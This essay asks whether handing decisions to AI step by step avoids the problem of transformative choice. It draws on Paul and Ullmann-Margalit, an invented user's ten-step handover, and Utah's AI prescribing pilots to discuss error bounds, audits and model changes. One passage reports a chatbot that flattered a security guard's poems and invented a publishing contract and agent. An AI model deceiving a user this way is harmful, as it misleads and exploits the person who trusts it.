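# Handing decisions to AI in small steps: does it avoid the problem of transformative choice?

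## What makes a large handover to AI hard to choose

A transformative choice changes the chooser's core values or preferences, and she cannot know beforehand what its outcome will be like for her. Having a first child is the standard example; emigrating and joining the army are others. The American philosopher L. A. Paul gave the idea its present form in her book *Transformative Experience* (2014) and related papers. People usually suppose that they should make such a choice by thinking about what each possible future would be like for them and choosing the best. Paul argues that nobody can do this rationally, because the chooser does not know the values she would need to compare and the choice will change them. In this report, "Paul's problem" refers to that argument.

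Delegation to AI means letting an AI system make or carry out decisions that a person or institution used to make. It can be slight, as when an assistant program keeps someone's calendar, or it can cover most of a person's life, including work, home, money, health and eventually their aims. A handover on that scale might be a transformative choice. People might avoid making it all at once by handing over a little at a time, seeing how it goes and taking decisions back if they dislike the results. Whether this solves the problem depends on what makes the large choice hard.

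### What a rational choice needs

The usual standard of rational choice is expected utility theory. The Zurich philosopher Daniel Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, lists what a person needs in order to follow it: beliefs about her options, about the outcomes each could lead to, about how probable those outcomes are, and about how much value each would have for her. She multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability, adds up the products for each option, and takes the option with the highest total:

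EV(option) = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

Villiger's example is a restaurant that specialises in shellfish. The diner does not know whether she is allergic, but she finds from a quick search that the chance of a reaction is roughly 3%. Suppose she values a good dinner at +10 and an allergic reaction at −100. The restaurant's expected value is then 0.97 × 10 − 0.03 × 100 = 6.7, which is higher than the 5 she gives the dull restaurant next door. The theory can allow for people doing this roughly and making mistakes, but they need a defensible figure for each probability and each outcome's value.

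### The value nobody can fill in

In a transformative choice, the person choosing cannot assign the v's. L. A. Paul's *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (2015) considers someone who is able to have a child and decides whether to do so by asking what it would be like. Paul compares her to Mary, from Frank Jackson's thought experiment, a neuroscientist who knows all the science of colour but has lived since birth in a colourless cell. Mary learns what red looks like only when she leaves and sees something red. Until then she cannot tell whether the sight will delight or terrify her, or how strongly, so she cannot assign a value to leaving the cell. On Paul's view, the prospective parent is in the same position. She can learn how to change a nappy by looking after a niece, but this teaches her little about what having her own child would be like.

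This is a stronger claim than that parents guess badly. A rough estimate would be enough, but Paul contends that a prospective parent has nothing to base one on. The rules that decision theorists have devised for choosing when the probabilities are unknown don't help her either. Maximin, for instance, is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, and to apply it she must still rank the outcomes by value. She could try to decide on other grounds, such as cost or the wish for an heir, but the unknown value might be large enough, in either direction, to outweigh everything she does know. Someone who stays childless because she is sure that she would hate being a parent has the same problem, since she too is relying on a value she doesn't know.

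### The values that will not hold still

The other half of the problem would remain even if she could foresee the outcome perfectly. In *Big Decisions*, the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit (2006) recounts the story of a man who hesitated to have children because he did not want to become boring, as all his friends had when they became parents. He eventually had a child, became boring as he had feared, and was happy. If v is his values beforehand and w is his values afterwards, being boring and happy scores low on v and high on w. The formula does not specify which to use, so his correct prediction did not settle whether he should have a child.

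The man therefore faces two separate difficulties, and solving one may not solve the other. With more information, he could in principle learn what the outcome would be, but he would still have to decide whether to defer to the person he is or to the person he would become.

### Opting

Ullmann-Margalit wrote about such decisions long before Paul's book. *Opting*, an essay from the mid-1980s, uses its title word for knowingly making a big personal decision, and gives such a decision four features. First, it transforms the person, changing her beliefs and desires so sharply that she becomes, loosely speaking, someone else. Second, it is irrevocable, because going back is impossible or prohibitively difficult. Third, she knows both of these things as she decides, and believes that she has a genuine alternative. (Ullmann-Margalit calls it *drifting* when someone makes a big decision without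 seeing that it is big.) Fourth, she keeps the option she rejected in mind and judges how her life has gone against it. One suggested example is Edward VIII, who gave up the British throne for the woman he loved.

Ordinary reasoning fails at such a moment because people judge what is rational for them by their beliefs and desires, which Ullmann-Margalit calls a rationality base, and opting changes how they form those beliefs and desires. In ordinary learning, a person changes some of her beliefs and desires, and can work out from the old ones and the new observation how the rest should change. When she opts, she cannot foresee her new rationality base, yet she has to choose it while reasoning from within what Ullmann-Margalit calls "the prison" of her present one. This does not make people who opt irrational, since they would be irrational only if there were a rational way of opting that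 they had failed to take. Ullmann-Margalit left open whether they can at least opt reasonably, and suggested that they might try to do so by breaking the decision into smaller ones.

The essay deals only with decisions about one's own life and excludes those that people make in an official role, such as a statesman's decision to go to war. It therefore doesn't cover a ministry that hands its casework to an AI system, or a whole society that comes to run on such systems. Paul's problem doesn't automatically carry over to these cases either, because a society has no single point of view from which to experience a future.

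### Is the outcome really unknowable?

Many philosophers think Paul exaggerates how little we can know about a transformative experience before we have it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* entry collects their replies. Elizabeth Harman argues that someone who has cared for a much younger sibling, or watched a close friend become a parent, has some evidence of what parenthood is like. Amy Kind argues that someone with a good imagination can start from babysitting and gradually work up to imagining parenthood. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa accept that we can't know what the experience will be like, but deny that this matters. They argue that if everyone who looks into a mystery box has a good experience, it is rational to look, even though nobody can describe what the experience is like. In support of the critics, Villiger (2024), in *Transformative Experience*,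 cites a meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli, who found that people forecast their feelings about transformative outcomes no worse than their feelings about familiar ones. Paul (2019), in *Reply to Symposiasts*, concedes that expert advice can supply the values missing from the chooser's calculation, but objects that the chooser still does not understand the life she is choosing. Choosing authentically, in Paul's sense, means relying on one's own assessment and deciding, with that understanding, what kind of person to become, and other people's reports cannot substitute for this.

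The strength of this reply depends on how much one cares about authenticity, and plenty of sensible people would look into the box. But Paul has another argument that is harder to answer. Even if everyone who has had a frontal lobotomy seems happy afterwards, that is no reason to have one, because the operation itself produced the contentment. Better forecasts do not help here, because the problem is the change in values. Richard Pettigrew proposes combining the values of one's past, present and future selves, giving each some weight, and choosing the option that scores best overall. Paul objects that this treats one's future self as a third party. It also requires a common scale for values that may have little in common.

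### Whether a handover to AI qualifies

A large enough handover to AI is plausibly a transformative choice. People considering one have far less testimony to draw on than people considering parenthood, because hardly anyone has lived for years with an AI system that decides most things for them. Childhood, or living in a household with a manager and an accountant, gives some idea of what it is like to have others decide. The sort of imagination Kind describes could start from there, though we don't know how close it would come to the real experience.

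AI systems may also change what a person values. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Eugene Yu Ji (2026) argues that they have begun to shape which futures people find desirable and think they can reach, as well as helping people reach the futures they already want. The paper opens with a security guard in Guangdong who worked twelve-hour shifts and wrote poems in his spare time. He showed them to a chatbot. Over several months it praised them, claimed to be negotiating a publishing contract with an advance of 100,000 yuan, and sent him to meet an agent in his town. Neither the agent nor the contract existed. The man printed more than five hundred pages of the conversation and took a train to the company's office in Hangzhou to ask for an explanation. This is one extreme case, and Ji's argument is conceptual and doesn't measure how often such things happen.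 But the man got an ambition from the chatbot and spent months preparing for it, even though he had only talked with the chatbot and had not delegated anything else to it.

Villiger thinks that no AI assistant, Ana's included, could work out whether its owner would be glad of the handover, even on generous assumptions. He sets aside bias and error and supposes that the AI draws correct conclusions whenever the relevant data exist. For a transformative choice, he argues, they do not exist, so AI cannot supply what the chooser lacks. Ji adds that a score or a probability may make such a future look more settled than it is. However, Villiger's conclusion depends on Paul's premise, and a critic who trusts the testimony of others will presumably also trust an assistant that compiles it.

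Most delegation is nothing like this, however. Villiger calls a choice easy when the person can in principle rank the options by her own values. For such choices, AI mainly makes the work faster and more accurate. Someone who lets a program find a restaurant saves ten minutes and is otherwise unchanged. Paul (2019), in *Précis of "Transformative Experience"*, similarly notes that even an unfamiliar food is an experience that nobody can know in advance, but that people just try it when little is at stake or the choice is easy to undo.

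High stakes do not make a delegation transformative either. *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices*, an essay in Tech Policy Press, argues that the case for delegating a decision depends on the structure of the choice and the values involved, whatever the stakes. Which stock will bring the best return is a question of fact even when a lot of money is at risk, while the best career for someone depends partly on what she values.

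Even a very large handover might leave some people much as they were. Paul told Templeton Ideas that parenthood transforms only those with a certain openness to changing what they value. But the person deciding may not be able to tell beforehand whether she would be transformed. For somebody worn down by illness or debt, the present may be bad enough to make an unknown alternative the reasonable choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, McKinnon has defended some decisions to undergo gender transition in this way.

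How hard a handover is to choose therefore depends less on its size than on whether the delegated decisions affect what the person knows, whom she deals with and what she wants, because she would draw on all three to judge the result.

### Ana's ten steps

Take an invented case. Ana has a job, a rented flat, some friends and an AI assistant, and over a few years she gives the assistant more and more to do:

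1. It reminds her of appointments and bills.
2. It drafts her messages, which she corrects and sends.
3. It sends the routine messages itself.
4. It runs her calendar.
5. It makes small purchases.
6. It manages her budget.
7. It selects the news she reads and the contacts she keeps up with.
8. It negotiates her job and her housing.
9. It makes medical and financial decisions for her unless she objects.
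10. It sets the goals that the rest of the list serves.

Each item is a step, meaning one limited extension of what Ana delegates, and the ten steps form a chain. Suppose a company offered her the whole chain at once, with no trial period and little prospect of taking her affairs back. If she understood what the offer involved, she would face a case of opting. She has never lived that way, so she could not say what it would be like. The assistant's influence over her news, contacts and goals could change the standards she would later use to judge whether the arrangement had succeeded. Whichever way she decided, she might compare her life with the one she had turned down.

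But nobody makes Ana that offer. She first gets reminders, which she loses nothing by trying. Some months later she gets drafted messages, which she can read before they go out, and by the time she considers letting the assistant send a few, she has seen hundreds of its drafts. At each point she seems to have what the formula requires: a fair idea of the outcomes, and values that will probably be much the same next month. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science treats it as an open question how far transformations of this kind are sudden and how far they are gradual. If Ana can reach the tenth step through choices that were each as ordinary as the first, she may never have to face the offer on Monday morning.

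## Breaking the handover into small reversible steps

People often deal with a frightening decision by trying a little of it first. In *Opting*, Ullmann-Margalit describes this as reducing the decision to ordinary size by breaking it into small, reversible steps. If marrying a particular man would be a case of opting for someone, she can live with him for a while to get some sense of what her life would be like, and who she would be, as his wife. If a university in a country she has never seen offers her a professorship, she can ask to teach there for a term, then perhaps bring her family for a year, before deciding whether to stay.

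The strategy addresses the two features of opting that Ullmann-Margalit thought hardest to bear, the sharp break in a person's life and the lack of any way back. After a year abroad, the academic knows what the department and the winters are like, and she still has a home to return to. Ullmann-Margalit expected that the academic would probably no longer see the final decision as a case of opting by then. Ullmann-Margalit thought it reasonable to proceed this way where possible, but acknowledged that it isn't always possible. Nobody can become a parent for a trial period, for example, and Edward VIII could hardly have given up the throne for a trial year.

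Handing decisions to AI seems well suited to small, reversible steps, because each task can be handed over separately. Ana can let her assistant run her calendar without involving it in her medical decisions. She can try it for a month and, at least early on, switch it off if she dislikes it.

From outside, someone who follows this strategy can look exactly like someone who is drifting, since both make a series of small decisions and end up far from where they began. They differ in what they believe. The academic knows that a big decision is coming and uses her term abroad to prepare for it, while a drifter sees only in retrospect that her small decisions together settled the shape of her life. Ullmann-Margalit cites the psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann, who observed that people can lock themselves into a career or a marriage by committing themselves a little more each time. They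 also report a study of lawbreakers, who often got into crime in the same way. Ullmann-Margalit suggests that the drifter is sometimes deceiving herself, ignoring signs from which an informed onlooker could tell that she has started on a course she can't reverse.

Ana could take the same ten steps either way. She is following the strategy if she saw the whole list at the start and sometimes stops to ask whether she wants to reach the end of it, but she is drifting if she accepts each new feature when the app offers it.

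### Two ways of passing a decision on

Ullmann-Margalit later returned to small steps in a paper with the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. *Second-Order Decisions* (Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit, 1998) examines the strategies people use to avoid making a decision or to make it less of a burden. A second-order decision is a choice among these strategies. The paper lists eight: rules, presumptions, standards, routines, small steps, picking at random, delegation, and heuristics, which are mental shortcuts.

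They compare the strategies by when the thinking gets done and who does it. A dieter who adopts a rule against dessert thinks hard once and then doesn't have to debate each menu. Someone who takes small steps thinks fairly little before each one, because the stakes are low. Someone who delegates also thinks little, but the delegate has to do the thinking when the decision comes up. Their example of someone who thinks hard both beforehand and at the time is Hamlet. On their account, a rational person tries to keep down the total burden of deciding and of making mistakes, and which strategy achieves this depends on the case. Delegation needs a trustworthy delegate. Small steps suit someone who lacks the information to lay down a rule, expects circumstances to change, or fears that a big move will have consequences she can't foresee.

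They support small steps with computer experiments by the German psychologist Dietrich Dörner. He asked people to solve the problems of a simulated region by measures such as improving the care of cattle, vaccinating children or drilling wells. Most of them caused a calamity because they did not see how one intervention would affect everything else. The few who succeeded took small, reversible steps and planned as they went along. Ana's position is similar in one respect, because her money, work and friendships affect each other and she can't foresee everything that a change in one will do to the rest. But the experiments tested whether people could foresee effects on a region, and did not put the participants' own values at risk, which is the other half of Paul's problem.

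Small steps also have drawbacks. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit mention that small steps make planning difficult, can require a lot of deciding in total, and can lead to many separate mistakes. They note that psychologists have linked the approach with both steady success and recurrent error.

In this taxonomy, small steps and delegation are separate strategies, but Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit say that taking small steps can also be seen as a form of delegation, in which a person passes the burden of deciding to her later self rather than to someone else. This makes sense if the later self will know more, or will be less ill, hurried or biased. In one of their examples, Jane lives with Robert before she decides whether to marry him, so that when she decides she will know far more about life with him.

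At each step Ana both passes some decisions to the assistant and leaves her later self to decide whether to go further. Her later self will know more about the assistant but may well know less about her own affairs, because the assistant has been looking after them. After two years of step 6, she will have seen balanced accounts throughout but might have no idea what her electricity costs. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit point out that anyone who delegates has to control the delegate, and that it may be enough to keep the power to end the arrangement. In a stepwise handover, Ana's later self holds that power. So the small steps protect her only as long as she can still supervise the assistant, and the more she delegates, the less practice she gets at the tasks she is supervising.

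They also warn about small steps. One cigarette, one slice of chocolate cake or one weekend's gambling can be a rational choice that does more good than harm, but a long run of such choices can end in harm or even disaster. (The self-torturer in a well-known philosophical puzzle gets into trouble in a similar way.) They recommend switching to a rule, such as no gambling ever, or a presumption, such as no cake except on special occasions. Ana could likewise decide at the start never to go beyond step 6. But people know roughly what cigarettes do, so they know where to set the rule. Ana chose small steps because she didn't know in advance where the trouble would begin, and she would need to know that to set a good rule.

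### What people do in practice

Researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development have begun to study how people make transformative choices in real life. In *The psychology of life's most important decisions*, Hechtlinger, Schulze and colleagues (2024) argue that laboratory tasks such as monetary gambles are too simple to show this, so they looked for traces of real decisions in personal narratives, books, online forums and news articles. According to the Max Planck Society's *How people make life's biggest decisions* (2025), they found five features that make such decisions hard: conflicting considerations, a change of self, uncertainty about how the outcome will feel, irreversibility, and risk. For each feature, they proposed simple strategies that people could plausibly use.

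They proposed "testing the waters" to deal with irreversibility. The first author explains how it works in *Shahar Hechtlinger*, an episode of the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's podcast. The person looks for a setting where her decision would have the fewest irreversible consequences, and takes a small step there. Somebody thinking of coming out might drop a few hints, or tell a few trusted friends before a larger circle. If the response is good, she goes on, and if it is bad, she looks for another controlled setting and stops if she can't find one.

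"Hedge clipping" is the corresponding strategy for risk. The person acts in small steps and limits how badly she could be hurt at each one. An emigrant does this by securing housing before leaving home. Ana would do it by letting the assistant spend only from an account that never held more than fifty euros.

Hechtlinger's main example of testing the waters is Christine Blasey Ford, who accused a nominee to the US Supreme Court of sexually assaulting her many years earlier. She first contacted a journalist through an anonymous tip line, then wrote to a senator on the Judiciary Committee. In Hechtlinger's reconstruction, each move revealed slightly more of her identity while keeping her and her family safe. The approach backfired, partly because her identity came out without her consent. Although her steps were small and careful, other people took away her ability to turn back.

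Hechtlinger and her colleagues recommend small steps for choices that are hard because they are irreversible or risky. For the two halves of Paul's problem, they recommend other strategies. When a choice will change the self, they propose choosing as one's ideal self would, and when it is uncertain how the outcome will feel, they propose learning from people who have already made the choice. They therefore give small steps a narrower role than Ullmann-Margalit did. She hoped that a trial would give the chooser a foretaste of her future self as well as a way out.

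The institute's team asked a representative sample of about a thousand people in the UK about big decisions they had made in the last two years. The most common decisions were about family, relationships, moving and work. Most people had used simple strategies that avoid trading one consideration off against another. But when asked how somebody else should make the same decision, most recommended a more complex weighing of pros and cons. Hechtlinger says in the interview that people didn't regret much, whether or not they had weighed things up.

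*How people make the most important decisions in their lives* (Hechtlinger, Hertwig and Schulze, 2025) reports five studies covering the UK, the US, India, Nigeria and Germany. In all five countries, people relied mainly on simple strategies, and those who did were as satisfied with the outcomes as those who deliberated in complex ways. What people did differed from what they recommended only in the Western countries.

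This comparison supports simple strategies over complex deliberation, but it is weaker evidence for small steps because it groups them with other simple strategies. Somebody who rules out every country far from her family, then every country without jobs, and moves to the one that is left has also decided simply, but she has taken no trial steps.

The satisfaction scores are hard to interpret too. Hechtlinger speculates that people regret little because they often can't go back, and so find reasons to prefer what they have. If she is right, their contentment may come from the change itself and doesn't show that they chose well by the standards they had when they chose. Paul raised the same difficulty with the contented lobotomy patients. People who can reverse their choice may even report more regret, because they have less need to persuade themselves that they prefer what they have.

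Hechtlinger, Paul and the psychologist M. J. Crockett have since applied the point to technology in *Study decision-making to understand how technology will affect behaviour* (2026). They were replying to another group's proposal to run experiments to predict how future technologies will affect behaviour, which would let a whole society try out a technology before committing to it. They object that the proposal overlooks how new technologies can transform their users' values and preferences in ways that nobody can predict.

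### When a step is an ordinary choice

A small step is therefore not automatically a harmless one. Taken together, the arguments of Paul and Ullmann-Margalit suggest four conditions that make a step an ordinary choice:

1. The chooser can assess it from her present experience.
2. It barely changes her values.
3. She can undo it cheaply.
4. It teaches her something before she takes the next step.

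Someone facing a transformative choice lacks present experience and settled values. If she misjudges a step, being able to undo it easily limits the damage. Ease is a matter of degree here, because people rarely restore a situation exactly. As Ullmann-Margalit says, they apologise, compensate or retreat, and get back to something close enough after spending some time or money. The condition about learning rules out steps taken too quickly to learn from. If Ana went through all ten in a week, she would finish knowing little more than when she started, and would in effect have made the whole handover at once.

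Step 2, in which the assistant drafts her messages, passes easily. Ana has written thousands of messages and can tell whether a draft sounds like her. Her prose may become a little blander, but that will hardly change what she wants from life. If she doesn't like the drafts, she can go back to writing her own. She also learns how often she would have regretted sending a draft unread, which is useful for step 3.

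With step 6, the household budget, the answer depends on how she goes about it. She has managed money herself and has been overdrawn, so she can judge much of the result. But a budget also expresses priorities. An assistant that cuts her evenings out to build up her savings is making a choice about friendship and security, and after a year she might come to think of quiet evenings as normal. She can take the budget back easily only if she has kept the passwords and some idea of where the money goes, and this gets harder with time. She could judge a draft in step 2 in ten seconds, but she can't tell whether a budget is any good until it has covered the annual insurance bill and, preferably, an unexpected expense such as a broken boiler. If she moves on to step 7 after six uneventful weeks, she won't yet know whether step 6 worked.

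Step 10 fails all four conditions. Ana has followed other people's goals before, as a child and as an employee, but she could object to them on the basis of her own, so she has little experience to judge this step by. The step consists of changing her goals, so a change in her values is more than a risk. She could still press the off switch, but she would decide whether to press it using goals the assistant had given her. Ullmann-Margalit similarly says of opting that once a person's core has changed, she may wish herself back in her old state, but returning to it is no longer a real possibility for her. Ana would also measure the step's success against the assistant's goals, so whatever she seemed to learn from it would be of doubtful use.

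On the list, step 10 is one item like the others. It is small only in the sense that there are nine before it.

Ana could reply that she should divide the handover further, as Ullmann-Margalit would advise. The assistant could set her a single goal for a month, perhaps learning some Portuguese, and she could then see whether she was glad of it. That is an ordinary choice, much like taking a friend's suggestion, because the rest of her goals are still her own and she can use them to judge the new one. But if she repeats this often enough, she will be judging the assistant's latest goal mostly by the goals it gave her earlier. Even if each new goal is as modest as learning some Portuguese, she will have fewer and fewer goals of her own to judge it by.

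### Paul's reply to Harman

A deeper objection would apply even if Ana took every step with care. It comes from Paul's reply to Elizabeth Harman's point about people who have cared for a much younger sibling. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul allows that Harman might have known what becoming a parent is like, but says that in that case having a first child would not be transformative for her, because she had already had the relevant transformative experience.

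In Ana's case, the steps seem either to transform her along the way or to fail to show her what the end is like. Suppose that after nine steps she knows what it would be like to live by goals that the assistant sets. By Paul's reasoning, she has already had the transformative experience, somewhere between the first step and the ninth, without ever deciding to have it. If the nine steps have instead left her much as she was, they haven't shown her what living by those goals would be like, and she would still be taking the tenth step without knowing.

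Ullmann-Margalit's academic fits both descriptions. After a year abroad, she no longer sees the move as a case of opting. She may have learned enough about the country to choose by the values she arrived with, or she may have become someone who belongs there. She would probably feel equally confident either way.

But the dilemma assumes that knowledge and change always come together. Paul's reply to Harman concerns knowing what an experience is like, and a person can often learn that without changing what she cares about. A teenager who looks after her baby brother for two years learns what broken nights are like, and may still want the life she wanted before. Ana can likewise learn at step 6 how it feels to have something else manage her money, and still want the same things from it.

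The dilemma holds only if she cannot learn what the endpoint is like without her values changing. This is plausible for some experiences. A large part of being a parent is caring about one child more than almost anything else, and it is hard to see how anyone could try that and then stop. Living by an assistant's goals may be similar, if it means caring about those goals and not just carrying out instructions.

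Changing along the way isn't obviously bad either. The encyclopedia describes love as a transformation that happens little by little. Smiling at a new acquaintance doesn't transform anyone, and neither does having coffee or dinner with them, but decades later each partner has become someone their younger self could not have imagined. Most people wouldn't think a good marriage is defective because nobody chose all of it on the first evening, but they would want to know whether both partners could have left, and whether they would have noticed a reason to.

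### How far imagination reaches

Amy Kind's view gives a reason to doubt the other half of the dilemma, the claim that steps which don't transform Ana can't show her the endpoint. Kind thinks imagining a transformative experience is harder than imagining an ordinary one, but only in degree. If she is right, the steps only have to bring Ana close enough to the final experience for her to imagine the rest.

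Some work described in the encyclopedia makes this more plausible. Zimmerman and Ullman model how people decide about unfamiliar things. In one illustration, a person sees a yellow grape for the first time and can form a reasonable view of it because she has eaten green and red ones. Sharadin adds that people can often predict the ordinary components of a new experience. Parenthood, for example, usually brings a shortage of money and sleep, and many people already know what both are like. By step 9 Ana would also know several of the components, such as how it feels to hear about a decision after the assistant has made it, or to let an objection period run out because she was tired.

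Arpaly also thinks that people could in principle work out what a transformative experience would be like, but that they are bad at imagining. For example, hardly anyone has considered that if a giraffe drank coffee, it would be cold by the time it reached the stomach, though the point is simple. People are also overconfident in their own imagination, so they dismiss others who could have told them what they missed. Ana is at particular risk of this after nine successful steps, because the tenth will seem familiar.

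Ana might try to rely on other users' reports instead, once enough of them have reached the end, but Moss explains why this is difficult. Suppose half of all women who give birth describe the experience as miraculous, but only 10% of those who decline an epidural do. A pregnant woman then can't put her own chance at 50% unless she knows that she won't decline one. Similarly, Ana would have to know that she doesn't differ in some such way from the users who were glad, and when a choice changes people, it may be unclear which differences matter.

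Even someone who could imagine the outcome perfectly would not know which values to judge it by, as the man who feared becoming boring found. Scaling up also works best when the next experience is more of the same. According to the encyclopedia, it is weakest for someone about to gain a new sense, because she has nothing similar to start from. Ana has more to start from. Up to step 6, the assistant does more and more of the work of getting her what she wants, and she can imagine each extension from the last. But step 10 is not more of the same, because there the assistant decides what she should want.

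The dilemma is therefore convincing about step 10 but not about most of the earlier steps, where Ana can learn a good deal without becoming a different person. Step 7 is the doubtful one, because the assistant begins to choose her news and the people she keeps up with. Although this step looks as modest as handing over the budget and is as easy to switch off, it affects what she hears about and whom she compares herself with, so it could change what she wants while she still thinks of the assistant as a convenience. If that happens, the transformation will begin three steps before the one she would have recognised as a big decision.

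## What a good record at one step shows about the next

People usually take the next step because the last one went well. At step 3, Ana lets her assistant send routine messages by itself because she has read several hundred of its drafts and would have sent nearly all of them. That is probably reason enough for routine messages. But the assistant's record covers one kind of task, done by one version of the assistant while Ana checked every draft, and the next step may change the task, the version or the checking. Even if none of these changes, a short record is weak evidence about rare errors.

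### A hundred prescriptions without an error

In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments to people who haven't seen a doctor about their acne. The service starts at $4.99 a month, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026). The app, built by Nolla Health, uses photographs of the patient's face and structured clinical data, and can only choose from a fixed set of treatments.

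*Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes a pilot in which the doctors' role shrinks in three stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it goes out. In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions on its own, and a physician reviews them daily. After that, a physician reviews a sample each week.

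Suppose the first stage passes without a single error. Let p be the chance of an error in any one case, and suppose that the cases are independent of each other. The chance of n clean cases in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the more surprising a clean record becomes, and statisticians conventionally stop at the value of p that would produce one only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the 95% upper bound on the error rate is p ≈ 3/n. The bound is 3% after 100 clean cases and 0.6% after 500.

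Now take a harm that occurs once in 10,000 cases. The system might, say, mistake an early skin cancer for a spot.

| Clean cases | Upper bound on the error rate | Chance of seeing no case of a 1-in-10,000 harm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 99% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 95% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 74% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5% |

A system that causes this harm once in 10,000 cases has a 95% chance of causing none in 500 cases. Seeing 500 cases without the harm therefore does almost nothing to distinguish it from a system that never causes the harm. Someone would need to see about 30,000 such cases to be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than one in 10,000. At that rate, the system would harm about 100 of the next million people to use it.

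Whether the delegation is worthwhile can depend on how often the harm occurs. Suppose a prescription is worth +10 to the patient and the harm −10,000, on the same sort of scale as the shellfish dinner. If the harm occurs in 0.01% of cases, the expected value of a prescription is about +9. If it occurs in 0.6% of cases, the expected value is about −50. A record of 500 prescriptions without the harm is compatible with both rates.

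The true error rate may be higher than the bound, because the calculation assumes that the physician notices every error. If she notices only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n. Some errors may be hard for her to notice, such as a bad reaction that starts three weeks later. The cases may also not be independent. A system that misreads one skin condition will probably misread it in everyone who has it, so a hundred patients with similar skin provide fewer than a hundred independent tests.

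A real record is also unlikely to be spotless. Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations. Deseret News (2026) reported that Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions in an earlier Utah pilot, puts its agreement with physicians' treatment plans at 99%. These are good figures, but disagreement in 1% of cases is a hundred times as frequent as a harm that occurs once in 10,000 cases. Most disagreements may be about which of two reasonable creams to use, and an agreement rate doesn't separate those from the dangerous ones. Reviewers in the Doctronic pilot also score each disagreement for risk, which is more informative.

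The acne pilot is not reckless, though. A hundred cases are enough to expose a system that gets one prescription in ten wrong, and a first trial should find such common faults. Rare disasters are unlikely mainly because the system treats only adults with milder acne and prescribes only creams and other treatments applied to the skin. Utah's regulators seem to reason this way too. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* page, the office is less willing to test a use when a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo. Much of the safety that people might later credit to the system's record therefore comes from limits on what it may do, and a further step could remove those limits.

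### When the next task is harder

Utah has already moved AI prescribing from an easier task to a harder one. Its first pilots covered only refills, where a doctor had already diagnosed the patient and chosen the drug. In the acne pilot, Nolla's system has to make the diagnosis. Years of faultless refills would not show that an AI system can tell acne from a condition that looks like it. The state put the acne pilot through a separate clinical review rather than relying on the refill record.

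The same problem can arise within a single pilot. At first, Doctronic could advance to the next phase after filling 250 prescriptions in total, even if most were for a few common drugs. If a group of drugs accounted for only five of those refills, and all five were free of error, the group's error rate could still plausibly have been as high as 45%. The state changed the rule so that each group of medications advances only after 250 prescriptions within that group. If all 250 are free of error, the upper bound on that group's error rate is 1.2%.

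A fresh trial for each type of task is the right remedy, but with ten groups of drugs, physicians must review 2,500 prescriptions instead of 250. Somebody also has to decide what counts as one type of task. If the groups are too broad, good results on easy cases can hide errors on hard ones, and if they are too narrow, there will be too many trials to complete.

Ana faces both difficulties at step 8, where her assistant negotiates her job and her housing. Its record with small purchases at step 5 is some evidence of how it will do at step 6, because paying bills also consists of many small payments, but it is very little evidence of how it will negotiate. She can't run a fresh trial of 250 negotiations, since she may change jobs only six times in her life. She could have the assistant practise on old job offers whose outcome she knows, or let it negotiate while she keeps the final word. Both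 would help, but neither would give her a record like the one she had with messages.

Step 10 cannot have such a record, because a trial requires agreement on what counts as an error. Everyone would agree that sending a message to the wrong person is an error. But when an assistant sets Ana the goal of becoming a manager, nobody can judge whether that goal is right or wrong without first deciding what she should want.

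### When fewer people check

The record comes from checking, so when a step reduces checking, evidence for the next step builds up more slowly. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a law firm's account of the refill pilot, says that physicians review a random sample of about 10% of prescriptions once a group of drugs has passed its first 250. At that rate, the system must issue about 300,000 prescriptions before physicians have reviewed 30,000. The sample also has about a 90% chance of missing any one serious mistake.

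This was central to a dispute in April 2026. Eleven of the fourteen members of Utah's medical licensing board urged the state to suspend the refill pilot, worried that the AI would come to authorise refills without enough clinical oversight. In its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Division of Professional Licensing replied that the pilot was still in its first phase, with a physician reviewing every refill, and was therefore already operating at the standard of care. That was a good answer about the first phase, but the board was worried about later ones, and the safety of a phase in which doctors check every refill is poor evidence about a phase in which they don't. The state's other safeguards are more relevant to that worry. It requires monthly reports, can cancel the pilot at any time, and says that its pilots advance "on evidence, not on schedule", so that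 a missed benchmark keeps a pilot from moving to the next phase.

The remedy is to keep checking some cases, chosen at random. People who check less tend to look at whatever seems odd, or at whatever they have time for. Ana might open a sent message only when a friend's reply puzzles her, and so miss mistakes that offend friends who don't mention it. If she reads every twentieth message, she can estimate how often the assistant makes mistakes overall.

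Random audits are good at detecting a common fault or a gradual decline, but they are likely to miss a single rare disaster, so people need another source of warning for that. In the refill pilots, pharmacists can pass any prescription to a physician at the company, and patients can ask for a human at any point. Audits also have to continue after a long run of good results, when they seem most like a waste of time.

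### When the model changes

A system can also change while its task and the checking stay the same. On 4 September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored four points higher than the company's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on a general index of AI models from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026). A business that had spent months checking Sol's work would have had good reason to switch to Astra, but its record would have covered only Sol's work.

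Suppose Ana's assistant sends fifteen messages a day and its maker replaces the underlying model every ten weeks, so that each model sends about 1,050 messages. Even if Ana read them all and never found a mistake, the upper bound for any one model would not fall below roughly one in 350. Reaching 30,000 messages would take five and a half years, and by then the assistant would have used nearly thirty models. Ana might not notice most of the changes, since the app could keep the same name and voice.

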